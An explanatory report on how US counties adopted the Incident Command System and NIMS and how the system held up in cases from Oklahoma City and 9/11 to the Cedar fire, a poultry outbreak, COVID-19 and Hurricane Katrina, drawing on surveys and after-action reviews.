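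Managers had to answer on behalf of every organisation in the county that was supposed to use NIMS, including police, public works, hospitals, schools and charities. They rated both what the county intended to do and what it did, on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 1 meant the county implemented NIMS minimally, 3 with modest modification, and 5 as designed.

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Counties |
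|---|---|---|---|
| Intended implementation | 3.59 | 1.04 | 294 |
| Actual implementation | 3.24 | 1.15 | 295 |

The average county therefore changed the system somewhat and did a little less than it intended. Jensen describes the scores as a bell curve, which would put about two thirds of counties between 2.1 and 4.4 for actual implementation, or from little more than minimal use to nearly full use. She found the same spread in every part of NIMS she asked about, from daily use to resource management.

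The true scores may have been lower. In a small follow-up in some of the counties, Jensen put the same questions to fire chiefs, heads of police or sheriffs, school administrators, elected officials and public health staff. The emergency managers consistently gave their counties higher marks than these officials did. Fire and public health departments reported the most complete use, and law enforcement and public works the least. Jensen warns that the sample was too small to generalise from.

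However, a score of 3 does not necessarily mean failure. Commanders fill only the posts they need, so a manager in a small county that rarely appoints a logistics chief might report "modest modification" even though the county is using the system correctly. The survey also covered all of NIMS without asking separately about ICS, which may have scored better, and it did not measure how well anyone responded to a disaster.

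Formal support for NIMS was much stronger than practice. In a 2018 survey of 397 counties by the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2019), 95 per cent formally endorsed it. This is compatible with Jensen's survey, because a county board can endorse NIMS in one meeting, while using it as designed means changing how several departments work every day. Most managers in Jensen's survey also thought NIMS was needed and a good idea, so outright opposition explains little of the gap.

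### Why some counties adopted it on paper

In the 2010 survey, 42 per cent of county emergency management programmes had only one employee, the manager, and nearly a quarter of those managers worked part-time. More than half of all managers also had other county jobs, such as coroner, fire marshal or animal control officer. Most programmes had a budget of $82,000 or less, and most received $40,000 or less in federal preparedness money. The manager had to report on the whole county but often had no authority over the sheriff or the school district.

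Jensen and Youngs found that the best predictor of how far a county implemented NIMS was whether its managers thought the policy was clear, addressed a real problem, had believable rewards and penalties, and came with enough training, support and time. The second-best predictor was the county's attitude towards NIMS, and the third was whether it seemed to have enough people to implement it. Rural location, budget, federal funding received and experience of disasters did not predict implementation once the researchers took other factors into account.

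Relations among local organisations also affected what counties did, but not what they intended to do. Departments that trusted one another and shared goals were more likely to follow through. A sheriff who dislikes the fire chief can agree to a plan and then run a separate command post during an emergency.

The statistical models explain about 40 per cent of the variation in intention and 43 per cent of the variation in practice, which is a lot for a survey of this kind. But missing answers left only about 148 and 132 counties in the models, respectively. The same person rated both the policy and the county's compliance, so an enthusiastic manager may have rated both generously. The models do not show that clearer guidance would by itself have led to fuller use.

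Hildebrand's *Are we better off?* points in a similar direction. It found that local emergency managers generally reported doing what federal policy asked, and were more likely to do so when they found its language clear. But they viewed NIMS differently from other federal demands. Hildebrand suggests that experienced managers may comply in name while playing down the parts they find useless and putting their effort into what their community needs. Such a manager might send everyone on the course, file the report, and keep responding to floods the way that worked last time.

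### Persuasion and money

FIRESCOPE took eight years, from 1972 to 1980, to get from its start to formal adoption by its partners, which were all fire or emergency agencies that had recently been through the same disaster. They had helped write the rules and were supposed to use them every day. The federal condition reached every state and county, and every profession involved in emergencies, within about three years of the directive. It gave them common terms and courses, and probably brought in many organisations that would never have volunteered, but it could not give them the years of argument and practice that the Californian agencies had gone through.

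Researchers did not survey the Californian agencies in the 1980s as Jensen surveyed counties in 2010, so the results can't be compared directly. Fire departments' high scores in her follow-up fit the idea that long use matters. During her talk, Robert Hare, a listener from New York, said that crews from his region had made minor changes to the system but still worked without trouble at an incident six hours' drive away. He credited the fire service's long history with ICS. But public health departments scored about as well, even though they adopted ICS much later. A profession can apparently take up the system under a mandate if it sees a use for it.

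Jensen thought local variations would do little harm in a disaster confined to a small area with few responders. She worried more about a disaster that crossed several states and involved every level of government, because nobody knew whether one county's modifications were compatible with another's. Jensen and Youngs concluded that federal pressure would eventually reach a limit. The federal government could write clearer guidance and offer more training, but apart from paying for joint exercises, it could do little to make a county's own departments get along.

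## Where has the system worked, and under what conditions?

Jensen's county survey left open whether ICS helps in an emergency, and most of the evidence on that comes from case studies. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007) compares the responses to five emergencies: two Californian fires that burned into towns, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the attack on the Pentagon in 2001, and Hurricane Katrina. Moynihan gathered testimony, interviews and after-action reports, which review what went well and badly in a response. He used software to label passages about factors such as trust or staffing so that he could compare each factor across the cases.

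The federal requirement already covered every kind of emergency, but Moynihan thought the evidence for ICS was good for forest fires and thin for everything else. In a later article, *Combining structural forms in the search for policy tools*, he argued that policymakers had relied too much on practitioners' claims.

Moynihan calls ICS a "hierarchical network". Responding to a large emergency takes more skills than any one agency has, so it requires a network of organisations that work together with none in charge of the others. It also requires fast, consistent decisions, which are easier in a hierarchy, so ICS puts a temporary hierarchy on top of the network. The incident commander can tell a borrowed crew where to go, but the crew's own agency still pays, promotes and disciplines its members, and they will return to it in a week or two. The commander therefore depends on goodwill more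 than the organisation chart suggests.

This led Moynihan to ask four questions about each case. How fast, large and unfamiliar was the incident? Who was in charge, and did everyone agree? Did the agencies at the centre have enough skilled people and equipment? And did the responders already have good working relationships?

### Oklahoma City, 1995

At 9.02 a.m. on 19 April 1995, a truck bomb destroyed about a third of the federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. City firefighters arrived first and set up the incident command. Soon afterwards, Fire Chief Gary Marrs, the police chief, the mayor and the senior FBI agent, Bob Ricks, met and divided the work. Marrs became incident commander, in charge of the rescue and the recovery of the dead. The police chief handled the security perimeter, the mayor handled public information, and Ricks handled the crime scene.

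They could easily have quarrelled over this. The law allowed the federal government to take control after an attack on its property, and FEMA at first wanted to, but Attorney General Janet Reno ordered FEMA to assist instead. Ricks had seen relations between the FBI and local police break down at Waco, Texas, and was determined to avoid a repeat. He and his successor accepted that rescue came before the investigation. In return, Marrs assured them that his firefighters would take care to preserve evidence.

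In effect there were two commands, which is hard to reconcile with FIRESCOPE's rule of one organisation per incident. The arrangement worked because both sides had agreed which command took priority.

Three of the four men at that meeting played golf together regularly. Local responders had also rehearsed a disaster together the year before in Emmitsburg, Maryland. One of them recalled that most people did their jobs without orders because they had no way to reach their supervisors. The exercise had apparently made up in part for the missing chain of command.

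The emergency was terrible, but there was little damage outside a 20-block perimeter, and local hospitals could treat the 426 injured people who came to them. The city had plenty of emergency equipment, and after President Clinton declared a federal emergency that afternoon, nobody had to worry about the cost.

Volunteers were harder to manage. Thousands came after seeing the news, and lorries arrived with supplies nobody had ordered. Some medical volunteers tried to set up their own triage area, and the Red Cross had more helpers than it could process. The FBI, worried about its crime scene, eventually issued more than 28,000 badges. Helpers were much easier to use if the commanders already knew them or if they came through one representative. The external affairs director of Southwestern Bell, the telephone company, knew Marrs and asked him what he needed. Her company then supplied 1,500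 mobile phones and a place for the command post. Construction firms organised themselves and sent a single contact.

The response received conflicting assessments. Moynihan quotes the state's after-action report, which called the bombing "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, quote a criticism from what appears to be the same report. The command post occupied three locations in the first few hours, and many supporting agencies brought their own mobile command posts, which weakened ICS early in the response. Both assessments may be fair, since four leaders can agree on their roles while hundreds of arriving responders are still looking for the command post. But a researcher coding such a report could reach quite different results depending on the passages chosen.

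### The Pentagon and the World Trade Center

On 11 September 2001 hijackers crashed an airliner into the Pentagon, in Arlington County, Virginia, and killed 125 people in the building and everyone aboard. James Schwartz, the county fire department's assistant chief for operations, arrived about ten minutes later and took command, according to Defense Media Network. His chief, Edward Plaugher, arrived soon afterwards but left him in charge because Schwartz had managed incidents more recently.

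Schwartz kept sole command for the first hours because he thought events were moving too fast for decisions by committee. At six that evening he called the main organisations together, explained how ICS worked and where his authority came from, and began the change to unified command. Unusually for a local commander, he gave senior posts to officers from other fire departments and invited FEMA into the unified command. Many local commanders feared that FEMA would push them aside, but Schwartz wanted its expertise and wanted to know where its people were. He believed that if his department had been slow to take charge, federal agencies "would have driven a truck through" the gap.

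A fairly small county department led the rescue and recovery at the Pentagon for ten days after the 9/11 attack. The FBI took command of the crime scene on 21 September, according to Firehouse's *Analysis of 9/11 Pentagon Response Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses*.

Arlington's firefighters used ICS on ordinary calls, as FIRESCOPE had intended, and Schwartz thought they could never have used it on a major one otherwise. *NCR's Rapid Response*, in American City & County, reports that agencies around Washington had practised responding together under the system for some time. After the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the county had also helped develop a local team to respond to terrorist attacks. The team prepared for chemical and biological weapons, so its plans did not fit a burning, partly collapsed building. But Schwartz said the friendships formed in the planning were what "managed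 the Pentagon". He already knew the FBI's liaison officer at the scene, for instance, who had spent three years working with local fire departments.

Moynihan found something close to a natural experiment in how two groups of firefighters responded. Fire departments from Virginia and the Washington, D.C., fire department all knew ICS and had instructions to report to a set-up point near the Pentagon. The Virginia crews reported there and joined Schwartz's organisation. The Washington crews did not stop there and in effect ran their own command. Moynihan attributes the difference to the fact that the Virginia departments had worked closely with Arlington and the Washington department had not. This is plausible, but the departments may also have differed in other ways, such as their discipline or their habits when working in another jurisdiction.

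The after-action report for Arlington County warned that firefighters and others who came on their own initiative, without telling the commanders, sometimes caused more problems than they solved. The report drew on interviews with about 475 responders, according to the Herald-Standard's *Report lauds response to Pentagon calls for better communication*.

In New York that morning, the fire department set up a command post in the lobby of the north tower about four minutes after the first plane hit. The police department ran its own operation, and the two never formed a joint command. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror*, each department considered itself operationally autonomous, and they had not prepared to coordinate in a major incident. Police helicopter crews could see the upper floors, but fire chiefs in the lobbies did not get their reports. Firehouse's *9/11 Panel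 Finds Heroism* (2004) lists "fractured command structures," poor communications and badly designed evacuation plans among the failings the commission identified, and says these may have added to the death toll.

The emergencies in Arlington and New York were too different to show that Arlington succeeded because it used ICS properly and New York failed because it did not. The commission's *Analysis* puts the whole New York disaster at 102 minutes, which is less time than Schwartz waited before he began to form a unified command. Between 16,400 and 18,800 civilians were at the World Trade Center, and the fires were about 1,000 feet above the street. The Pentagon was one low building that responders could reach and secure. The plane hit a newly renovated section that held about 850 workers but would have held 5,000 at full occupancy. American City & County warns against comparing the two responses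 at all.

The vast majority of civilians below the impact zones in New York escaped, partly through their own efforts. A joint command could not have put out the fires, but it could probably have got warnings from the helicopters to the fire chiefs sooner, which might have saved firefighters' lives.

### Fires that moved faster than the plans

The two wildfires in Moynihan's comparison are a hard test of ICS. Because fire agencies had used the system for years, inexperience explains less of what went wrong.

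The Laguna fire of October 1993 (not the 1970 fire of the same name) burned into the coastal city of Laguna Beach. The Orange County and Laguna Beach fire departments formed a unified command, but two other large fires in the area had already taken many of the available crews. At its fastest the fire burned 100 acres a minute, too fast for help that was hours away to be much use. Responders could not hold a line until the third day. The fire destroyed 441 homes. More than 26,000 people left the area, and nobody died.

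The Cedar fire began on the evening of 25 October 2003 in the Cleveland National Forest and had entered the city of San Diego by the next morning. Within about half a day, responsibility for the fire spread from the US Forest Service to the state forestry department and then to the city fire department. The federal and state agencies had long experience with ICS, but the city department was one of the worst funded in the country for its population and lacked officers with ICS training. In its own review, the city department admitted that plans repeatedly became obsolete, over many hours, before it had a command structure to carry them out. Responders set up additional commands because the central one could not keep up.

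A review of all the southern Californian fires that autumn found that plans "rarely remained valid beyond six hours". With 12-hour shifts, a night plan begun at noon would usually be out of date by the time the first crew left the briefing at six. A shorter operational period would help only if the staff could also prepare plans much faster, with fewer meetings and less checking.

Many firefighters therefore acted without orders. The reviewers distinguished "independent action", in which crews had no working command to turn to and did what they believed commanders would want, from "freelancing", in which crews ignored a working command. Incident commanders accepted that independent action was sometimes unavoidable, but they worried that they could lose track of crews and that crews who felt the command had failed them might not want to rejoin it.

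Agencies that had taught ICS to the people directing crews on the ground, as well as to senior officers, were "decidedly more effective" both before and after a unified command was in place. Shared terms and habits seem to have helped crews even without the formal structure.

Personal contacts also helped. During the Laguna fire, Orange County's duty officer telephoned people he knew to ask for engines, and he had much more success than his counterparts at other fires. This was good for Laguna Beach, but two other fires were burning nearby, and if every duty officer in a region did the same, the region would be back to something like the system of 1970.

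### Sick poultry and a pandemic

Unlike a bombing or a fire, a contagious disease has no scene where a commander can stand and see much of the problem. In October 2002 a federal laboratory confirmed an outbreak of exotic Newcastle disease in southern California. The virus is harmless to people but kills nearly all unvaccinated poultry that catch it. *Leveraging Collaborative Networks in Infrequent Emergency Situations* (Moynihan, 2005) describes how a task force of ten main state and federal agencies, with thousands of temporary workers, eliminated the disease in 11 months.

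The agencies had planned for an outbreak on commercial farms, like the last large one in the 1970s, but this time 96 per cent of the premises they investigated were backyards. Infected commercial sites held more than 120,000 birds on average and had owners whom officials already knew, while infected backyards held about 59 birds. Many of the backyards belonged to people who bred birds for cockfighting, which was illegal, so they had good reason not to call a government veterinarian. Workers had to go door to door, often in neighbourhoods where most people spoke Spanish.

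The state veterinary service and its federal counterpart, part of the US Department of Agriculture, shared command from the start. Their senior officials already worked well together. The state kept federal officials involved while the outbreak was legally a state matter, and federal officials did the same for the state after they declared an emergency in January 2003. One official from each service jointly led the area command, which eventually oversaw six incident command posts.

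The veterinarians were used to relying on expert judgment instead of orders, and few had managed a large emergency. Officials from the Forest Service and the state forestry department knew ICS well but little about poultry disease. The two groups had to work out together how to apply the system to an outbreak. Forest Service staff mentored the veterinarians, who took up positions that a fire agency would have required them to train for first.

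The task force also had to cope with staff turnover, which is seldom a problem in a three-day fire. Agencies lent most of their people for about three weeks at a time, so new staff arrived just as others had learned the job. In February the task force had nearly 1,700 people, with an average of 40 newcomers a day and sometimes as many as 125. The managers learned by trial and error to keep the most senior people in place, send returning staff back to their old positions, and have each person overlap with a replacement for three days. Later they began to rotate whole teams, as the Forest Service does. They wrote down procedures as they learned them, and returning workers had to read the latest version and sign for it.

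All this took months, but the disease spread slowly enough to allow it. The figures compare well with the outbreak of 1971 to 1974.

| | 1971–1974 | 2002–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 33 months | 11 months |
| Cost of eradication, in 2003 dollars | $250 million | $176 million |
| Birds destroyed | About 12 million | More than 4.5 million |

ICS deserves only part of the credit. During the outbreak, scientists developed a test that gave results in hours instead of more than a week, so teams could reach infected premises much sooner. New software also carried information from field workers to commanders. The earlier outbreak was mainly on commercial farms, where a single infection could lead to the slaughter of a hundred thousand birds. The number of birds destroyed is therefore a poor measure of how well either group of officials was organised.

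COVID-19 lasted far longer than the poultry outbreak, but the United States still did not settle who was in charge of the response. The Department of Health and Human Services led the federal response at first. In March 2020 the White House gave FEMA the lead for operations, under a task force chaired by the vice president. A few months later FEMA began returning responsibility for medical supplies to the health department. That September the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the two agencies put in writing who would do what during this handover. In January 2022 the GAO added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk federal programmes. It had reported weaknesses in that leadership, including unclear roles, for more than a decade.

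Unfamiliarity with incident command only partly explains this. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, had worked with the model before the pandemic. *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, published by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, is about the agency. The pandemic also removed the mutual aid the system relies on. In the spring of 2020 every state wanted the same masks and ventilators, so the most important work was dividing scarce supplies across the country. That is a task for multiagency coordination, and responsibility for it moved back and forth within the federal response.

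### Comparing the cases

Moynihan concluded that ICS works better when responders face a limited number of manageable tasks, in a limited area, without intense time pressure, and in a network of manageable size. It also helps if responders have experience with ICS, the main agencies are capable and well supplied, and people already work well together. Katrina met almost none of these conditions. The first four conditions describe the emergency itself, so to a large extent the system does best in the emergencies that are easiest to manage.

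The table sets out the other cases. "Familiarity" means experience with ICS.

| Case | Speed | Size | Familiarity | Clarity of authority | Prior relationships | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | Sudden, then stable | One site | Fair, after a joint exercise | Clear, with a separate FBI command | Strong locally | Mostly praised |
| Pentagon, 2001 | Sudden, then stable | One building | High in Arlington | Clear | Strong, except with Washington's fire department | Mostly praised |
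| World Trade Center, 2001 | 102 minutes | Two towers, over 16,000 civilians | Partial | Divided between police and fire | Weak | Most people below the impact escaped; coordination failed |
| Laguna fire, 1993 | Hours | One of several large fires | High | Clear, but often too slow | Strong | 441 homes lost, no deaths |
| Cedar fire, 2003 | Hours | Federal, state and city land | High, except in San Diego | Changed as the fire spread | Mixed | Plans repeatedly out of date |
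| Newcastle disease, 2002–2003 | Months | 932 infected premises in several states | Low among veterinarians at first | Clear and shared | Strong between the lead agencies | Disease eliminated |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Years | Whole country | Varied | Federal lead shifted | Varied | Over a million deaths; auditors found lasting faults in leadership |

The entries are judgments, and seven cases cannot show which condition matters most. Oklahoma City and the Pentagon had nearly everything in their favour: a compact site, a capable local department, leaders who knew one another, and a clear commander. They therefore can't show whether good relationships would have been enough without the compact site. The Newcastle disease case suggests that a widespread, unfamiliar emergency can still end well if it moves slowly and the leaders cooperate, but it is only one case, and a new laboratory test also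 helped.

The sources are also weak evidence. People write after-action reports after they know the outcome, so they may remember more trust in a response that succeeded and more confusion in one that failed. Some of the writers were assessing their own agencies. The emergencies were also famous ones, with long reports for researchers to study. Thousands of ordinary incidents, in which ICS may have worked well or made no difference, left no such record.

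Even the successes may have gone less smoothly than they appear to outsiders. Donahue and Tuohy reviewed reports from large incidents over two decades, then brought together 11 experienced incident managers for a day. When they asked which problems came up every time, several managers immediately named unclear, conflicting and isolated command structures, and everyone else agreed. One said they all wanted ICS "but we don't share one system". Each profession trained separately, and the training was often too simple to teach people how to make decisions as a team.

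The most convincing evidence comes from comparisons within a single emergency, because the speed and size of the event are roughly the same for every group. In the 2003 fires, agencies that had trained people at every level did better than agencies that had not. At the Pentagon, crews who knew Arlington's firefighters joined the common command, while crews who knew ICS but not the firefighters stayed outside it. Neither comparison includes a group that faced the same emergency under a different system, so they are better evidence of how to prepare people for ICS than of whether another structure would have done as well.

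## What happened to the system in Hurricane Katrina?

Hurricane Katrina hit the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, almost 18 months after the federal government published NIMS and made ICS the national standard. It was the first major disaster in which responders were supposed to use NIMS together with the National Response Plan, a new plan for coordinating federal agencies with states, cities and private organisations. According to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), the storm affected nearly 93,000 square miles and 138 counties and parishes (Louisiana's equivalent of counties), made about 300,000 homes uninhabitable and killed 1,330 people. Moynihan, writing a year later, puts the death toll at more than 1,500.

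A House select committee and the Senate's homeland security committee also investigated. The White House review, which the president requested, covered only the federal response, so it is a poor guide to what state and local officials did. In *Additional Views*, six senators, including Lieberman and Levin, endorsed the Senate report but added their own criticisms of the White House, which they said had not cooperated fully with the investigation.

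### 26 August to 5 September

On Friday 26 August the forecast track shifted towards New Orleans, and the governors of Louisiana and Mississippi declared states of emergency. Louisiana officials later said they had not fully understood the shift until Saturday.

On Saturday President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana, which let FEMA move people and supplies into place before the storm. Under the National Response Plan, his declaration also made Katrina an "Incident of National Significance", a category for which the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the federal response. By seven that evening the National Weather Service was warning that water could come over the levees in New Orleans, a city mostly below sea level.

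On Sunday morning, Mayor Ray Nagin ordered everyone to leave the city and opened the Superdome, a sports stadium, as a refuge of last resort. State officials said they had meant it only for people too ill to leave. FEMA had stocked it with five lorry-loads of water and two of ready-made meals. More than a million people left the region in about 40 hours, but many who had no car or were too frail to travel alone stayed behind.

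The storm reached Louisiana at 6.10 on Monday morning, and the levees began to fail within hours. Over about 18 hours, 6 to 20 feet of water covered some 80 per cent of New Orleans. The White House and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not learn of the flooding until early Tuesday. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, promised Governor Kathleen Blanco that 500 buses would arrive within hours to take people out of the city.

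On Tuesday afternoon Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, declared Katrina an Incident of National Significance, although it had already been one for three days. He also appointed Brown as Principal Federal Official, his personal representative in the disaster area. The Defense Department formed Joint Task Force Katrina, under Lieutenant General Russel Honoré, to direct active-duty troops. Nagin opened the Convention Center as another refuge, but federal officials did not find out about it until later in the week.

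That night Phil Parr, who led FEMA's advance team in New Orleans, worked with the Louisiana National Guard on a plan to empty the Superdome by helicopter. They thought the evacuation would take 30 hours and were ready to start on Wednesday morning. But Blanco had told the head of the state's Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, to ask Honoré for active-duty help, and nobody had told FEMA. Early on Wednesday Landreneau ordered his officers at the Superdome to stop planning because Honoré would take over. The House committee's report, *A Failure of Initiative*, cites Parr's estimate that this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

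According to Moynihan, the buses reached the Superdome on Thursday 1 September, three days after Brown's promise. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006) dates the start of the city's evacuation to 31 August and counts more than 22,000 people moved over four days. Its account includes people picked up from several places, which may explain the earlier date. A rescue mission, the first official presence at the Convention Center, arrived there on Friday. Both buildings were empty by the end of Saturday, but some evacuees were still waiting on highways on Monday 5 September.

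### A late declaration and an unused plan

Chertoff testified that he knew his declaration was unnecessary and had made it to have something in writing before a cabinet meeting. But Robert Stephan, who had led the drafting of the National Response Plan, had the impression that the Secretary's staff did not know they had made a mistake until he told them, according to the Senate committee's chapter *Failures in National Response Plan*. The declaration had no legal effect either way, but the episode suggests that some of the people in charge of the plan did not know one of its basic rules.

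The decision not to use the plan's Catastrophic Incident Annex probably mattered more. In most disasters the federal government waits for a state to ask for help, which officials call a "pull" system. The annex allowed federal agencies to "push" people and supplies towards the disaster without waiting for a request. DHS officials later argued that it was only for events that came without notice, but the annex contained no such limit.

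A supplement to the annex was meant to list, hour by hour, what each agency would send. It was 99 per cent complete in late 2004, but the Defense Department then withheld its approval because officials disagreed over who would pay for certain medical care in a public health emergency. They settled the matter around 6 September 2005, eight days after the storm. Even a complete supplement would have had limits, since the official who chaired the planning group called it mainly a way to speed up delivery of resources the plan already identified.

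### Louisiana without a unified command

The plan called for the senior federal and state officials to run the response together. These were William Lokey, the Federal Coordinating Officer, whom the president had appointed under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law, and Colonel Jeff Smith, his state counterpart. Both worked at the state's emergency operations centre in Baton Rouge, but they did not set joint objectives until 11 September or complete a joint incident action plan until 14 September. That was 16 days after landfall, long enough for 32 operational periods of 12 hours each.

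Smith told the House committee that there were "three separate Federal commands". He meant the office he shared with Lokey, the Principal Federal Official's staff, and Honoré's task force. Lokey admitted that he was not in charge of all the federal operations in the field.

The National Response Plan called the Principal Federal Official the "lead federal official" but gave the post no authority to direct anyone, including the Federal Coordinating Officer. Only the coordinating officer could commit federal money. Bruce Baughman, Alabama's emergency management director, told senators that Louisiana in effect had "two people in charge". The plan barred the Principal Federal Official from having another job that might be a distraction, but Brown kept running FEMA while he held the post, and he had never taken the training course for it.

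FEMA officials said that Brown at least kept to the limits of his role as Principal Federal Official. His successor, Coast Guard Vice Admiral Thad Allen, set up a separate command in New Orleans and began directing operations himself. On 21 September the government also made Allen the coordinating officer for all three affected states, which gave him the authority he had lacked. Stephan said that the plan's designers had never considered giving both posts to one person.

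DHS had reason to expect this. In April 2005 it held a large exercise, TOPOFF 3, that simulated a plague outbreak in New Jersey and a chemical attack in Connecticut. Participants were confused about the same two posts, and DHS acknowledged in a report that May that people at all levels had been unsure of their roles. It held no other large exercise of the plan before Katrina.

Honoré's task force took requests directly from parishes, although these were supposed to go through the state and then FEMA. Lokey said this broke the rules but praised Honoré for "doing what had to be done to get things moving". But nobody could see all the requests, which was much the same problem fire chiefs had faced with engines in 1970. Landreneau asked for troops through at least three channels, and Lokey thought the final records would show a lot of duplication and many gaps.

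In New Orleans it was often unclear who was in charge, even among people in the same building. National Guard officers at the Superdome said the police were in command, while the senior police officer there said the Guard was. Scott Wells, Lokey's deputy, arrived on 31 August and found "nobody in charge, and no unified command". At a dry spot called the Cloverleaf, where rescuers dropped people off by boat and helicopter, the crowd grew to between 6,000 and 7,000. Two state police officials who were there never learned which agency had set up the medical station.

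A fire chief who took part in the response told Donahue and Tuohy that you could hardly go two blocks in New Orleans without finding another incident command post. The people running each post assumed that a larger structure would form above them, but nobody knew how to form it. Many agencies therefore used the vocabulary of ICS, and perhaps its organisation chart, without following its rule that an incident has only one command.

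### Lost radios and untrained staff

Officials need to communicate to share a command, but the storm put 38 emergency call centres out of action and cut more than 3 million telephone lines, according to *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*. The Baton Rouge centre had been holding conference calls with the parishes, but after Monday morning's call, during landfall, it could not hold another for 11 days. Lokey could not speak directly with Parr in New Orleans. For such situations, FEMA had a lorry fitted out as a mobile command centre with about 30 workstations, but it was too large to get into the flooded city.

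The city abandoned its operations centre when City Hall and its generator flooded. The Louisiana National Guard lost its headquarters and had to set up again in a parking structure at the Superdome. Jefferson Parish was also badly hit, but it kept its centre working throughout, despite telephone failures and a shortage of fuel. It had put the centre and the generator on the upper floors of an old concrete incinerator. Some of the losses elsewhere were therefore avoidable.

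The state centre in Baton Rouge survived but was overcrowded. Its main room was designed for about 50 people and held about 200, and politicians and celebrities came through with camera crews. The centre had only 40 trained full-time staff, or 20 for each 12-hour shift, and relied heavily on National Guard soldiers who were not emergency managers. Before landfall, FEMA had tried to write quick plans for six kinds of work, such as rescue, shelter and medical evacuation. Wells said state staff were busy with the evacuation and helped with only one plan, for distributing supplies.

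On 30 and 31 August, while New Orleans was under water, a consultant taught ICS to the state's staff. "If people don't understand ICS, we can't do ICS," Wells told the Senate. The committee agreed that lack of training was perhaps the most important reason for the failure to form a unified command in Louisiana. It judged that Lokey and Wells knew the system well. But many federal staff did not. The White House review, as quoted by Donahue and Tuohy, says that people at the joint field office, where federal and state staff were meant to work together, often lacked "even a basic understanding" of ICS.

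Louisiana officials rejected much of this criticism. Smith said it was always clear that he ran the state centre, and he called Brown's claim that nobody was in charge "just plain bull". Lokey was less critical than Wells and thought there was at least a minimal joint command. The House committee listened to recordings of the conference calls before landfall and found them orderly, with Smith clearly directing them. The recordings don't settle the argument, because there were no calls during the days that matter most.

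Separate commands still worked well in the search for survivors. Rescuers saved an estimated 50,000 people, and the Coast Guard carried out more rescues in the first week than in all of 2004. Wells complained that the Coast Guard's senior officers refused to meet FEMA and the state to plan joint operations. But Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, thought separate commands for the Coast Guard and the National Guard were a good way to divide the work.

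Jones may have been right about lifting people off roofs, since a helicopter crew needs little outside help to do it. But someone also had to decide where to take the survivors and make sure they would have food, water and a bus there. *A Failure of Initiative* reports that some people spent days on high ground without food or water after their rescue.

### Mississippi

*Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* (Carwile, 2006) is the main account of a working unified command. William Carwile was the Federal Coordinating Officer in Mississippi, so he was assessing his own operation.

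Carwile and two state officials, Robert Latham and Michael Womack, formed the unified command. Latham and Carwile moved to the coast after the storm, while their deputies and most of the staff stayed in Jackson, the state capital, to handle requests. The leaders ran the ICS planning cycle together and set new objectives every morning. The state's National Guard commander and its public safety commissioner later joined the unified command because the response depended on their people and equipment.

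Carwile also changed ICS by giving each section two chiefs who reported together, one from the state and one from FEMA, instead of the usual one. The operation paired branch directors and division supervisors in the counties in the same way. Carwile says this was necessary because some counties had no local commander able to organise a response, and he testified to senators that it is very hard "to build from the bottom up if there is no bottom". The arrangement could easily have produced conflicting orders, but Carwile says it worked extremely well.

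The inspector general's review gives this account some support from outside Carwile's team. It found that federal and state officials in Mississippi had set up joint operations immediately, and it credited relationships from earlier exercises and Hurricane Dennis that July. State managers had taken NIMS training that summer. FEMA was short of leaders, so it borrowed people from the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management who knew ICS from fighting fires.

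| | Louisiana | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,096 | 228 |
| Worst damage | Storm damage, then flooding of most of New Orleans | Wind and storm surge along the coast |
| Joint objectives | First set on 11 September | Set daily, by Carwile's account |
| ICS training | Consultant taught state staff after landfall | State managers trained that summer |
| Joint Task Force Katrina | Operated under its own command | Did not deploy troops there |

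The death counts are early figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General, dated January 2006. They are a poor way to compare the two command structures because the disasters were so different. The storm destroyed whole neighbourhoods in Mississippi and moved on, while in New Orleans the floodwater stayed and tens of thousands of people were trapped. Carwile acknowledges the difference and declines to judge the response in Louisiana.

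In parts of Mississippi, much of local government collapsed. Waveland lost all its public buildings and its emergency supplies, including a reserve ten miles north of the city. Hancock and Pearl River counties lost their operations centres. State and federal officials could still form a unified command there, as long as they had a base outside the damaged area and a way to put staff into the counties.

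State officials and FEMA staff in Mississippi still could not get enough supplies. FEMA officials in the field said the state received less than half of the water, ice and meals it asked for between 27 August and 5 September. When they tried to trace an order, they were told it was "in the pipeline". Carwile thought this part of the response would have looked like a success if the goods had come on time. That is probably too generous, since the people waiting for ice had no way of knowing when it would arrive. Some requests may also have been larger than necessary.

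Alabama, where two people died, had a similar problem on a small scale. On the night of the storm, its state centre met a police request for rescue vehicles in 71 minutes. But Mobile County, which asked FEMA for four extra staff the same day, had to wait until 21 September.

### Was it the system, the training or the storm?

Harvard researchers Howitt and Leonard argue in *Beyond Katrina* that ICS has limits that training cannot remove. They distinguish "routine" emergencies, which can be severe but are familiar enough to practise for, from "crises", which involve something new. ICS works well when everyone agrees on the goals, as at a burning building, where firefighters should save lives first, then property, without taking undue risks. But it gives incident commanders no political authority to choose between goals that elected leaders disagree about, and it has no good way of connecting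 commanders with those leaders.

The dispute over troops in Louisiana fits this argument. Federal officials wanted to put the National Guard and active-duty forces under one command, and Blanco refused. The Guard reported to her, while the active-duty troops reported to the president and the Secretary of Defense. A better-trained planning section could not have decided which side should give way. Moynihan also points out that ICS requires responders to follow the incident commander but does not specify who that should be. At the Superdome, two organisations could each accept this rule and still expect the other to take charge.

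Carwile's changes are also evidence against the simplest version of the system, in which a local commander builds a team and asks for help from above. But he kept the system's daily planning cycle, forms, common titles and limited spans of control, and he thought they reduced the chaos. His experience is better evidence that ICS needs adapting for a catastrophe than that it is useless in one.

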